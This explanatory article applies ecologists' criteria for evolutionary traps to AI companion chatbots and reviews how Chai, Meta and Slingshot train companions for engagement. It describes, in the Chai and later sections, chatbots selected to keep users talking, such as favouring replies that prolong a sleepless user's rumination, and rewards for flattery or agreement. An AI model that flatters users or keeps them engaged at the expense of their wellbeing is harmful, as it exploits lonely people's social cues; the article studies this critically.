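# AI companions trained for engagement as evolutionary traps for human social preferences

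## What an evolutionary trap is and how one is proved

An evolutionary trap is a situation in which an animal prefers an option that harms it, because a feature that once marked a good option no longer does. Biologists have described such traps in insects, birds, fish, reptiles and mammals, mostly in places that people have altered faster than the animals could adapt. Mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt, which reflects light much as water does. Sea turtle hatchlings, which find the sea by the light of the open horizon, crawl inland towards lit beachfront buildings.

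Something similar could in principle happen to people. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. People judge company partly by signs such as warmth and attention. Training a chatbot on its users' reactions may lead it to give those signs more reliably than a friend does, and some users may then prefer it to human company that would do them more good. But companions may well simply help their users. Ecologists face the same difficulty in telling a harmful attraction from a harmless one, and have worked out fairly strict rules for doing so.

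### Cues, and the beetle on the bottle

A bird choosing a nest site in spring cannot know how many predators will be around when its chicks hatch. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) starts from this problem. Because animals cannot see the consequences of a choice in advance, they rely on cues, which are perceptible features such as the density of shrubs or the length of a rival's tail. Natural selection favoured animals whose cues predicted fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. But a cue is only an indirect sign of fitness, and it stays reliable only as long as the environment maintains the connection. After a sudden change breaks that connection, the animal still prefers the same cue but no longer gets the fitness benefit.

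Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, used "evolutionary trap" for any decision that goes wrong in this way, including decisions about food, mates and timing. They kept the older term "ecological trap" for when an animal chooses a poor habitat.

In the best-known example, male beetles try to mate with beer bottles. In September 1981 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle trying to copulate with a discarded "stubby", a squat brown beer bottle, by a road near Dongara in Western Australia. Males of this species search for the flightless females from a metre or two above the ground. Females are larger than males, golden brown, and covered in small bumps. The bottle was brown and shiny, much larger than a female, and had a band of small bumps near its base. Gwynne and Rentz set four stubbies on open ground. Six males mounted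 them, and none left until the researchers pushed it off, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). One male held on while ants bit at its genitals. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*, so glass lying by a road was not enough to attract them. Gwynne and Rentz proposed that the stubby was a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one it resembles.

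Gwynne later told Williams (2011), in *Nature mimics*, that males that make this mistake keep trying until the sun or the ants kill them. But Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, reports that nobody thought the species was in danger, since most of the bush has no bottles in it.

The evidence is poor for the popular story that the brewers removed the bumps from their bottles to protect the beetles. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, write that a change of design eliminated the trap, and KUNC's account gives concern for the beetles as the motive. Anthony Desmond, a district manager in the state's parks department, told Mitchell that newer stubbies are mostly darker and lack the bumps, but he called the brewery's kindness to beetles a "rumour". The males had not become any more discerning, as Desmond's rangers had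 recently watched dozens of them try to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

The beetle is weaker proof of a trap than its fame suggests. The field test put out bottles but no females, so it measured whether males were attracted to bottles, not whether they preferred them to females. Robertson and Blumstein say that males ignored fertile females nearby, and they may well be right, but a strict test would have offered both.

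### How a trap comes about

Robertson and Hutto describe three ways a trap can form. First, a poor habitat can become more attractive without improving. A restoration project might do this by planting shrubs in a poor area, if a bird judges habitat by the density of shrubs. Second, a good habitat can become worse while staying just as attractive. Foresters might spray it with insecticide, which kills the insects the bird will need later in the season but leaves the foliage it looks for as green as before. Third, both changes can happen together. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the area looks better than before but is worse.

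How far the cue moves determines how bad the trap is. If planting brings the poor area up to the look of a good one, the bird cannot tell them apart and settles in either. That is an equal-preference trap. If planting takes the shrubs beyond anything found in nature, the bird prefers the poor area, which is a severe trap. The distinction can be written compactly. Let A and B be two options that are both open to the animal, let *p* be the probability that it picks each one when it could have either, and let *w* be the fitness that follows. There is a trap when

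*w*(A) < *w*(B) and *p*(A) ≥ *p*(B),

and the trap is severe when *p*(A) is strictly the greater. Robertson and Hutto expect severe traps to do more damage to a population, because they pull animals out of good habitat, whereas an equal-preference trap only catches its share.

Animals can also make the opposite error and avoid something good. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists the underuse of good habitat and the avoidance of safe places that look dangerous alongside the more familiar errors. Ecologists call the neglected option an undervalued resource, and some call the situation a perceptual trap. In the notation above, it can look exactly like a severe trap, since an animal that avoids the better of two options chooses the worse one. The two cases differ in which option's cues are misleading, and this matters for companions. A person might talk to a chatbot instead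 of a neighbour because the chatbot is extraordinarily appealing, or because talking to the neighbour seems more awkward than it would be and the chatbot is merely a way to pass the evening. The companion could also be the undervalued option, if its reputation puts off people who would benefit from one.

### What counts as proof

To demonstrate a trap, on Robertson and Hutto's account, a researcher has to establish three things:

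1. Individuals preferred one option to another, or chose the two equally readily.
2. Some reasonable measure of fitness differed between the options.
3. Fitness was lower in the preferred (or equally preferred) option than in the other available one.

Preference is the hardest of these to show, and the one that researchers most often assume. It is the likelihood that an animal takes one option when another is available. Counting animals does not measure it, because a meadow may be full of young birds that prefer the wood but were driven out by older birds. Robertson and Hutto therefore want evidence of choice: which sites migrants occupy first in spring, where the dominant animals live, which sites residents refuse to leave, which sites stay full in years when the population is small, or, best of all, an experiment that offers both options at once.

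Most of the argument about companions will depend on the word "available" in the third criterion. An animal in a bad place is in a trap only if a better place was open to it. A bird that nests in a poor hedge because every good hedge is taken may be making the best choice it can. Similarly, a housebound widower who talks to a chatbot because he has nobody else is not in a trap if the chatbot leaves him somewhat better off than silence, even if a friend would be far better. A person who ignores friends' calls to talk to the same chatbot might be. Friendships lapse without use, so a person could start with a better option available and lose it after a year of heavy chatbot use, a complication with no close parallel in the bird studies.

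Robertson and Hutto applied their rules to 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap, or that others had cited as showing one, and five passed. Only eight of the 45 contained a reasonable measure of preference, while 18 relied on density. Another five used artificial nests, which can show where predators strike but not where a bird would have chosen to build. Robertson and Hutto judged three of the five passing papers strong because the researchers had replicated their plots or trials.

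In one of the strong studies, Weldon and Haddad cut clearings of different shapes in a forest, some with far more edge than others, and followed indigo buntings, small songbirds that like forest edges. Older males, which can choose their territories, went disproportionately to the clearings with the most edge and returned to them in later years. Birds there raised fewer young, presumably because nest predators also like edges, which makes this a severe trap by the third route. A weaker, unreplicated study found an equal-preference trap in chestnut-collared longspurs, which arrived at the same time in native grassland and in fields of an introduced plant but lost more nests in the planted fields. Another study did not confirm a suspected trap. Goldeneye ducks clearly preferred nest sites close to the shore and the forest edge, but the researchers detected no harm from nesting there.

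Later reviews have found more traps, but they don't suggest that traps are the usual result of a changed environment. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and kept 43 that showed a preference for a poor option, or no preference between it and a better one, and measured the poor option's effect on survival or reproduction. They included only species whose status conservationists had assessed, so 43 is not a full count of the studies with such evidence. In *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, Swearer, Morris and colleagues reviewed 518 studies of how sea animals respond to human disturbance, most of which were not designed to test for traps. Just 18 combined an experimental test of preference with a direct measure of survival or reproduction. Six of these fitted a trap, seven showed animals choosing well, and five found no clear difference in fitness. These numbers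 are small, but they are the nearest thing to a base rate, and they don't justify presuming that an attractive novelty is a trap before someone has measured its effects.

Even the studies that pass have limits. Robin Hale and Stephen Swearer's systematic review, *Ecological traps* (2016), notes that most of the research compares a few neighbouring patches of habitat and looks at behaviour, so the effect on whole populations is largely unknown. Robertson and Hutto warn that a choice that harms an animal this season may benefit it over its lifetime, so a short study can mistake a beneficial choice for a harmful one.

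### AI companions and the signals that shape them

Some traps are designed, unlike the beer bottles that happen to attract beetles. Swearer and colleagues point out that fishermen have caught octopuses since at least the third century by sinking pots of the size in which an octopus likes to shelter. The octopus prefers the pot and dies as a result, which satisfies all three criteria. AI companions resemble the pot only in that someone adjusts them according to how their users respond. It is still an open question whether the adjustment harms users.

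A developer can train a model to produce replies that raise user approval or engagement. User approval is a person's immediate positive reaction to a reply, such as a thumbs-up or a high rating. Engagement is how much and how often people use the product, which firms measure by conversation length, return visits and similar counts. Both signals are informative, since people tend to approve of help and to come back to things that are good for them, but neither measures whether the person is better off a month later. A flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up, and a person may return every night to something that is making them lonelier. Training that strengthens whatever earns approval or return visits could raise both a companion's attractiveness and its value, or it could raise only its attractiveness, which is Robertson and Hutto's first route.

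It takes little for people to respond socially to a machine. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, draw two conditions for this response from decades of research on computers. The machine has to give social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and it has to seem like a source of communication rather than just a channel for someone else's. People don't have to believe the machine is human. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build the early chatbot ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. By the 1990s, experimenters had found that people prefer computers that flatter and praise them.

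Current systems are far better at this, and people use them a great deal. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the companion platform Character.AI of 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search. They also cite an earlier estimate that people spent four times as long in its conversations as with ChatGPT. An ecologist would call these figures densities. They show where people are, but not what those people would have chosen if good human company had been available at the same time. Kirk and colleagues also quote a blogger whose account is closer to evidence of preference. The blogger fell in love with a chatbot that never tired or replied more slowly, and enjoyed talking to it more than to "99% of people". This is only one person's account, though, and it includes no measure of the outcome.

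### Benefit in place of fitness

The outcome is harder to measure in humans than in buntings, whose fledglings researchers could count at the end of the summer. Human generations last decades, companions built on modern language models have existed for only a few years, and the number of children a person has depends on income, housing, contraception and much else. The number of children is also a strange measure of how well someone's life has gone, since a woman who wants no children and has none has not been harmed by that.

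Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, where they applied the idea of evolutionary traps to humanity as a whole. They chose to consider wellbeing alongside biological fitness, and they call this a pragmatic choice while theorists still disagree about what fitness means for a species whose culture evolves as well as its genes. For AI companions, the natural substitute for fitness is a narrower measure, called benefit here, which covers wellbeing, loneliness, and contact with other people. Psychologists have established ways of measuring all three, and each can change within weeks.

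This substitution makes comparison harder because benefit, unlike fitness, has several components that can change in opposite directions. Someone may feel less lonely after three months with a companion but also see friends less often, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. In such a case, the honest course is to report both results without declaring a trap.

Self-report is also a problem because wellbeing and loneliness scores come from the same person whose judgement is in doubt, whereas researchers can count a bunting's fledglings whatever the bunting feels about its territory. A pleasant conversation can raise a score taken straight afterwards for much the same reason that it earns a thumbs-up. Scores taken weeks later and records of time spent with other people are less affected by this.

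Using benefit in place of fitness also weakens the theoretical argument. Selection shaped preferences to serve reproduction, not happiness, so people may always have wanted some things that made them miserable. Evidence that a person prefers a companion and feels worse for it therefore does not by itself show that a formerly reliable cue has become unreliable. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that warmth and attention used to come mostly from people who would in fact help. The assumption is plausible, since attention takes time that a person could spend elsewhere, but it is an inference about the past that no experiment on present-day users can confirm. A companion that meets the three criteria with benefit in place of fitness would be a trap in a somewhat looser sense than a forest clearing is.

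### Earlier attempts to apply the idea to people

Ecologists have used "trap" almost entirely for nonhuman species. Writers on humans usually speak of evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait works badly because the present environment differs from the one that shaped it. Mismatch is a broader term because it doesn't require a preference or a better alternative, so back pain caused by office chairs is a mismatch even if nobody likes the chairs.

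Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues applied the term "trap" to human societies. Through seminars, questionnaires and workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, they drew up a list of 14 traps for humanity. These include climate overshoot, misinformation and "technological autonomy", in which automated systems that people rely on come to diverge from human needs. Another, the loss of local social ties as digital life reduces face-to-face contact, is closer to the concern about AI companions. Their criteria are much looser than Robertson and Hutto's. The process must have begun as adaptive, it must show signs of harm to wellbeing or be hypothesised by researchers to cause future harm, and it must have a mechanism that makes escape harder. A process can therefore qualify without observed harm, and without evidence that people prefer it to a better alternative. The group describes the exercise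 as a first step rather than conclusive, which seems right.

Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, sort features of AI by whether they serve or work against motives that evolutionary psychologists regard as basic, including affiliation, status, self-protection, and finding and keeping mates. They class some features as matches, such as those that help people find partners or work, and others as mismatches that may lead to stress, poorer mental health or fraud. The article is conceptual and reports no new data. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare*, argue that technology in general oversupplies solutions and stimulates evolved adaptations too much or too little, so that each remedy creates a need for the next and a lasting match is unlikely.

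The standard objection to such accounts is that they are easy to invent and hard to test. For almost any new product, one can find an ancient motive that it touches and a bad outcome that follows, and call the result a mismatch. If the outcome is good, the same motive can be used to explain a match. Loose definitions make the problem worse. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* tries to supply a precise definition and observes that scientists have mostly worked without one. Yong and Kanazawa's thesis is open to the objection because, if matches fail only in the long run, any trial in which companions reduce loneliness can be dismissed as too short.

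The objection is serious against mismatch as a label, but weaker against a claim that something is a trap in the ecologists' sense, because specific findings can refute such a claim and in ecology they often have. The claim that companions are traps would fail if people with willing friends available mostly chose the friends. It would also fail if they chose the chatbot but, over a reasonable length of time, were no worse off on any component of benefit than those who had spent the same hours with people.

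## Mayflies on asphalt: how a copy becomes more attractive than the original

Mayflies are an unusually clear example of how a bad option can come to attract an animal more strongly than a good one, because they follow a cue that researchers can measure with a camera as easily on a road as on a river.

### How mayflies find water

Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. Direct sunlight vibrates in all of these directions at random, but light that bounces off a smooth, flat surface vibrates mostly horizontally, which physicists call horizontal polarization. The degree of polarization runs from 0% for light that vibrates at random to 100% for light that all vibrates one way. Until people began to build with glass and asphalt, water was the main source of horizontally polarized light on land, and insects that breed in water evolved eyes that detect it.

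Water polarizes light imperfectly. Some light enters it, scatters off the bottom or suspended mud, and comes back out vertically polarized, which partly offsets the horizontally polarized light reflected from the surface. Ripples disturb the pattern further. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so an insect sees only what the surface reflects. A smooth, dark road can therefore produce the visual signal of water more strongly than a stream does, even when the road is dry. Solar panels, with smooth glass over a dark backing, have the same effect. In *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, Fritz, Horváth and colleagues (2020) report that mayflies landed in large numbers on smooth black plastic, while almost none landed on a dark surface that had the fine texture of rose petals and polarized light less.

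In the classic experiment, reported in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) laid 1 m by 2 m sheets of different materials on an asphalt road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. They counted the mayflies that landed on a patch 10 cm square in 30 seconds. On the evening of 23 May 1996 they made 14 counts for one species. The shiny black plastic received 530 landings in total, the shiny white plastic 10 and the aluminium foil 4. At the height of the swarm, 166 mayflies landed on the black patch in 30 seconds and none on the other two.

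The other sheets helped to rule out simpler explanations. Matt black cloth was about as dark as the plastic but attracted almost no mayflies, so darkness alone could not explain the attraction. Neither could brightness, since the mayflies ignored the foil, or temperature, which was the same for all the sheets. The plastic polarized 55% of the light it reflected, the matt black cloth 9% and the foil 3%. When the researchers held the plastic vertically, which would make the polarization vertical too, the mayflies lost interest. When they kept it level and carried it slowly along the road, the swarm followed.

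Kriska and colleagues concluded that the road could be a supernormal stimulus compared with the creek. They saw six species mate over the asphalt and lay eggs on it, in packets of 6,000 to 9,000 that all died, so the road clearly harmed the mayflies. It is less certain that the mayflies preferred it, because the researchers counted landings on test sheets but not how many females chose the road and how many chose the creek. The road also had open sky above it, which mayflies need for mating, and warmer air, which prolonged the swarming by about 15 minutes. At the angle used to compare surfaces, dry asphalt polarized only 31% of the light, which is within the range of natural water. The road's advantage was over this particular creek, which was rippled and shady and polarized light strongly only in places.

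Female mayflies flying upstream sometimes leave the water at a bridge and continue along the asphalt road, according to *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017).

### Stronger polarization, more insects

Horváth, Bernáth and Molnár (1998), in *Dragonflies Find Crude Oil Visually More Attractive than Water*, offered insects a direct choice between water and a copy. For about two weeks they left a tray of crude oil and a tray of water in a field some 500 m from a lake. The oil caught 50 dragonflies and the water 2. But the researchers had covered the bottom of the water tray with pale soil to imitate the local puddles, and from the angle they measured, the water polarized only 4% of the light, vertically. It therefore hardly looked like water to a dragonfly, and a deep, dark pond would have been a harder test.

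Later experiments varied the cue in steps. In *Degrees of polarization of reflected light eliciting polarotaxis*, Kriska, Bernáth and colleagues (2009) filled trays with salad oil over backgrounds ranging from white to black, so that the darker trays polarized light more strongly. They set the trays out for mayflies and horseflies, and reanalysed the dragonfly catches from a similar experiment that Horváth's group ran in 1997.

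| Tray | Degree of polarization | Mayflies caught | Horseflies caught | Dragonflies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17% | 15 | 1 | 25 |
| Light grey | 24% | 23 | 2 | 42 |
| Medium grey | 32% | 35 | 3 | not used |
| Dark grey | 55% | 132 | 22 | 69 |
| Black | 92% | 734 | 83 | 67 |

Catches of mayflies and horseflies rose right up to the top of the scale, and the black tray caught more than five times as many mayflies as the next one. Dragonfly catches levelled off after dark grey.

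Natural water polarizes roughly 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, according to *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018). The team set out oil trays beside five tributaries of the Hudson River and caught 6,720 flies. The trays polarized 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and 99% of the light they reflected. All seven fly families common enough to analyse responded most strongly to polarization above the natural range.

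There are two reasons for caution about this result. Fritz and colleagues give a wider natural range, 15% to 90%, so only the 99% tray would be unnatural. And at 10 m from the river, two families, the biting midges and the long-legged flies, came to the 99% tray less than to the 87% one. Nobody has a good explanation for this dip, which did not appear at 5 m or 50 m.

Some insects are harder to fool. For *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) put out trays in western Mexico, with and without water, that polarized light either strongly or weakly. A few species preferred the strongly polarizing trays and others responded to water or colour, but most species at each site were not attracted to the trays. This is good evidence that many species are not attracted by polarization alone. But the strongest trays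 reached only about 80% polarization, so the experiment did not test whether an unnaturally strong signal would attract them.

### Why a preference can run past the natural range

Suppose that in nature, more strongly polarized water was usually better for eggs. *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* (Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that stronger polarization could have indicated deeper or calmer water. *Reflected polarization leads chironomids oviposition habitat selection* (Lerner, Meltser and colleagues, 2008) reports that for midges it can also indicate how much food the larvae will find. An insect that always flew to the strongest signal would then have chosen well, and so would one that did the same but avoided anything above 80% polarization. The preference has no upper limit because, as long as nothing above 80% existed, both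 insects would have left equally many offspring and selection could not have favoured either.

The premise will not hold for every species. The most common dragonflies in the table breed in small, pale, alkaline ponds, which polarize light weakly, so they would gain little from seeking out the strongest polarization. That may be why their response levels off.

This argument explains why a preference could continue beyond the natural range, but not why it would, since the cautious insect would have done just as well. Research on instinct and learning helps explain why. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen made supernormal stimuli famous through experiments on animals such as herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at a parent's bill. In 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near its tip than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The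 rod exaggerated a few features that the chicks respond to and left out everything else.

Learning can produce a similar effect within one lifetime. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not when the wavelength was slightly longer. When Hanson showed them a range of colours, the pigeons pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which had never earned them food. Pigeons that had not learned to reject the longer wavelength pecked most at 550. Psychologists call this peak shift, because the strongest response moves away from what the animal has learned to reject. Insects have had to tell water from land, which polarizes light weakly. If evolution works like learning here, they may respond most to light that is more strongly polarized than the light from ordinary water.

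Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued in a 2003 review that supernormal stimuli and peak shift are much the same phenomenon. They also found that responses to a quality such as hue usually form a hump, which training can push to one side, while responses to an intensity such as loudness often keep rising past the familiar level. In an experiment with Liselotte Jansson, they trained chickens to peck at an average woman's face but not at an average man's, or the reverse. The birds' preferences among a series of other faces then closely matched those of university students. Chickens presumably have no evolved interest in human beauty, so a general ability to tell two things apart seems enough to produce such preferences.

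### Open-ended and peaked preferences

When someone adjusts the copy to increase the response, the result depends on how the response *R*(*x*) changes with the strength of the cue, *x*. If *R* keeps rising, as it did for mayflies, an optimizer will strengthen the cue until it reaches a technical limit, and the copy will end up unlike anything in the animal's past. If *R* levels off, the optimizer gains nothing by strengthening the cue past that point. If *R* peaks at some value *x*\* and then falls, the optimizer will stop there, however powerful it is. Successive versions of a product should therefore keep getting more extreme if preferences are open-ended, and settle down if they are peaked.

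A peaked preference offers less protection than one might expect, because originals vary. A creek polarizes light strongly in one place and weakly in another, so the average response to it is lower than *R*(*x*\*), while a copy can stay at *x*\* all the time. The copy can therefore be more attractive on average without exceeding anything in nature. An optimizer might also find a separate peak for each individual. People may well have peaked preferences for many social cues, and participants in one four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI preferred moderate warmth to the maximum. This is a reason to doubt that companions will become ever more gushing, but a companion could still be warm to just the right degree every time, which no friend can be.

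### Traps built on purpose

Evolutionary traps that kill animals by accident might also work as pest control. In *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017) propose that wildlife managers build traps deliberately, in the same three ways that accidental ones arise. Some farmers already do something similar by growing plants around their maize that give off a rich mixture of the chemicals that stem-boring moths look for. The moths lay their eggs on these plants instead of on the maize, and the larvae cannot develop there.

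In the Galápagos, managers eradicated more than 230,000 feral goats from three areas. Hunting on the ground and from the air removed about 99% of them, but the rest were very hard to find. The managers fitted captured females with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" sought out the survivors, and hunters followed the signal. To lure the wariest males, the managers later sterilized some of the females and used hormones to bring them into heat. The Judas goats were real goats behaving normally, so the company they offered was genuine, but it now led hunters to the survivors.

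To build such a trap, a designer has to know which cue the target uses, through which sense, and in what circumstances, and these can differ even between closely related problems. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?*, found that bass spent longer near food-coloured plastic pellets, whereas carp spent longer near plastic that smelled of food. Fritz and colleagues describe an anti-reflective glass for solar panels that was less attractive to horseflies but much more attractive to some mayflies, perhaps because it looked like calm water. White lines make a panel less attractive to many insects, but Forgan and colleagues found that the best pattern may depend on the family of fly.

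A developer who trains a chatbot on people's reactions doesn't need to know which cues attract them, because the training can strengthen a cue that nobody has identified. A pest controller also checks whether the target is harmed, but a developer can't learn from ratings and return visits whether users are harmed.

### Cheap and costly signs of friendship

Applying this to AI companions is an inference from the insect experiments and the theory of signals, not a finding about chatbots. If human company has an equivalent of polarized light, it is probably a mixture of cues, which might include attention, agreement, availability, and disclosure (telling someone personal things).

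Most signs of friendship involve some sacrifice or risk when they come from a person. Someone who spends an hour listening to one friend can't spend it with anyone else, and answering the phone at three in the morning means losing sleep. Telling a secret gives the listener the power to spread it. Agreement is an exception because people can flatter each other without giving anything up, so it is informative mainly when it comes from someone who often disagrees or who will have to defend it in front of others.

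A cost makes a cue informative only if it deters people who don't really care. Suppose that someone gains *b* from being accepted as a friend, and that giving the cue costs *c*(loyal) if they intend to stay and help and *c*(indifferent) if they don't. The cue separates the two kinds of people when

*c*(loyal) < *b* < *c*(indifferent).

Spending many evenings listening to someone probably meets this condition, because it is pleasant if you like them and tedious if you don't. A chatbot gives up almost nothing when it produces any of the four cues. It can reply to any number of people at any hour, it faces no consequences if it agrees with a bad plan, and any childhood it describes is invented. Its attention is therefore much weaker evidence than a person's that help will follow.

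The comparison with mayflies is weakest here, because attention may be partly good in itself. Polarized light matters to a mayfly only as a sign of water and does nothing for its eggs, but someone who describes a terrible day to a patient listener may feel better whether or not the listener would ever lend them money. If that is mostly what people need from company, an AI companion is simply an easier way to get it. But people also need things that used to come with the attention, such as a lift to hospital or an honest warning about the person they are about to marry, and a companion could offer plenty of attention without providing those.

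## Chai's chatbots: what training for longer conversations selects

Chai Research, founded in Cambridge, England, runs an app on which people talk to AI companions that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. The company's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai made its chatbot more engaging by using people's behaviour to decide what it would say next. The system is no longer in use, but it is simple enough to explain in full.

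### How the system chose a reply

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The team trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. To improve it, they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so the team labeled replies by what users did next. A reply got a 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it and a 0 otherwise. Setting *K* to two worked better than setting it to one, and raising it further did not help.

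People stop talking to a chatbot for many reasons that have nothing to do with its last reply. The app cut off non-paying users after 70 messages a day, for example, so a good reply could get a 0 because it came just before the cut-off. With millions of examples, random errors like this largely average out, but a systematic bias does not. Suppose a woman can't sleep after a quarrel with her sister. A reply that persuades her to go to bed and ring her sister in the morning gets a 0, while one that keeps her going over the quarrel gets a 1.

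The team then trained a reward model, which is a model that predicts how users will respond to a reply. It took in the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimated the probability that the reply would earn a 1. In the live app, the chatbot wrote *N* different replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score:

chosen reply = the *r* in {*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ} with the greatest *R*(*r*), where *n* = *N*

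and *R*(*r*) is the reward model's score for reply *r*. Engineers call this best-of-*N* selection. Chai normally used *N* = 4. Raising it to 16 made conversations about 14% longer still, but every doubling of *N* doubled the cost of running the chatbot. Speed mattered too, since an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

Best-of-*N* selection made the chatbot's replies more consistently engaging without changing the chatbot itself. Every reply that users saw was one it might have produced without selection.

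### Longer conversations and returning users

The team's main outcome was mean conversation length, or MCL. For *n* conversations,

MCL = (|*C*₁| + |*C*₂| + … + |*C*ₙ|) / *n*,

where |*C*ᵢ| is the length of conversation *i*. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations can swing an average like this, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. That makes statistical sense, but it leaves out the users most likely to be overusing the app.

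They tested each reward model in a live A/B test, which randomly assigned users to either the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with the reward model. These tests usually lasted 12 hours. The most successful reward models went on to a 30-day test with groups of at least 10,000 new users. This test measured retention, the share of users active on a given day after their first conversation.

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention. The largest gain in length in the detailed results is 54%. The reward model accounted for about 37 points of that, and the rest came from switching to a version of GPT-J with different additional training. Using ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 points to the gain in length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. An app with more users can therefore collect more data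 and select replies more effectively.

One 30-day experiment compared different labels. Besides continuation, the team used the app's retry button, which users press to get a different reply to the same message.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
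| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real. Perhaps people came back because the chatbot annoyed them less often, even though each conversation was hardly longer. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length.

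In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) found a similar split in the complete chat logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. The tenth of users who came back most often had shorter conversations than average, and the tenth with the longest conversations came back less often. This is weaker evidence than Chai's because it is only a correlation, and part of it may be a statistical artefact. Someone who visits only once or twice can easily have an extreme average, so the group with the longest average conversations will include many people who rarely visited. Zo also remembered almost nothing between sessions, which Brinkman and Grudin think may have disappointed people who had confided in it.

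Long conversations and frequent return did go together for people who came to Zo for a relationship, the users most relevant to a possible trap. Users whom the analysts classed as seeking friendship averaged 12 sessions of 23 exchanges each, and those who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 10 sessions of 40. People who just wanted conversation averaged 4 sessions of 18.

Neither Chai's experiment nor the Zo study measured whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to be engaging and entertaining, and assume people talk longer because they enjoy it. That may well be true of most users, many of whom use the chatbots for fiction. But conversations would also get longer if lonely people found it harder to stop. Chai compared its chatbot only with other versions of the chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether anyone preferred the chatbot to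 human company.

### What companies have done since

Chai went beyond selecting among replies in May 2023, when it began using reinforcement learning to change the chatbot itself so that chat sessions were less likely to end, according to a timeline published by the company. The company credits later training methods with raising engagement by 20% in March 2024 and 15% in March 2025. In December 2025 it introduced much larger models, and both screen time and revenue rose by 25%. Chai still advertised best-of-*N* selection among its methods in 2025, and claimed that its users had 30% more app sessions than ChatGPT's mobile users.

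*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), another Chai paper, acknowledges that retention may not measure what is really of interest, but it adopts time spent per user instead. In a July 2026 press release, CHAI (2026) reported revenue of more than $100 million a year and said it was working to protect customers' long-term wellbeing. The release describes content moderation and staff attempts to break the safety system but gives no measurements of wellbeing.

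A company can fail even when people use its product heavily. The companion platform Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the platform will close if no suitable buyer comes forward.

Meta has been more open about its methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta paid trained annotators to judge which of two replies was more engaging, and supplemented their judgments with predictions of users' reactions. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. Over the project, the share of replies with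 a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The published results cover engagement, style and how well the characters followed instructions, but not users' wellbeing.

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health support chatbot Ash, has paid more attention to the gap between engagement and benefit. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things that Ash's users might do next, such as gain an insight, complain or return within a few days. They then tested different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding replies only for getting the user to agree produced a predicted gain in retention 95% as large as the gain from their preferred mixture of 26 signals. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as confiding less. Rewarding long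 messages drew out rumination and distress.

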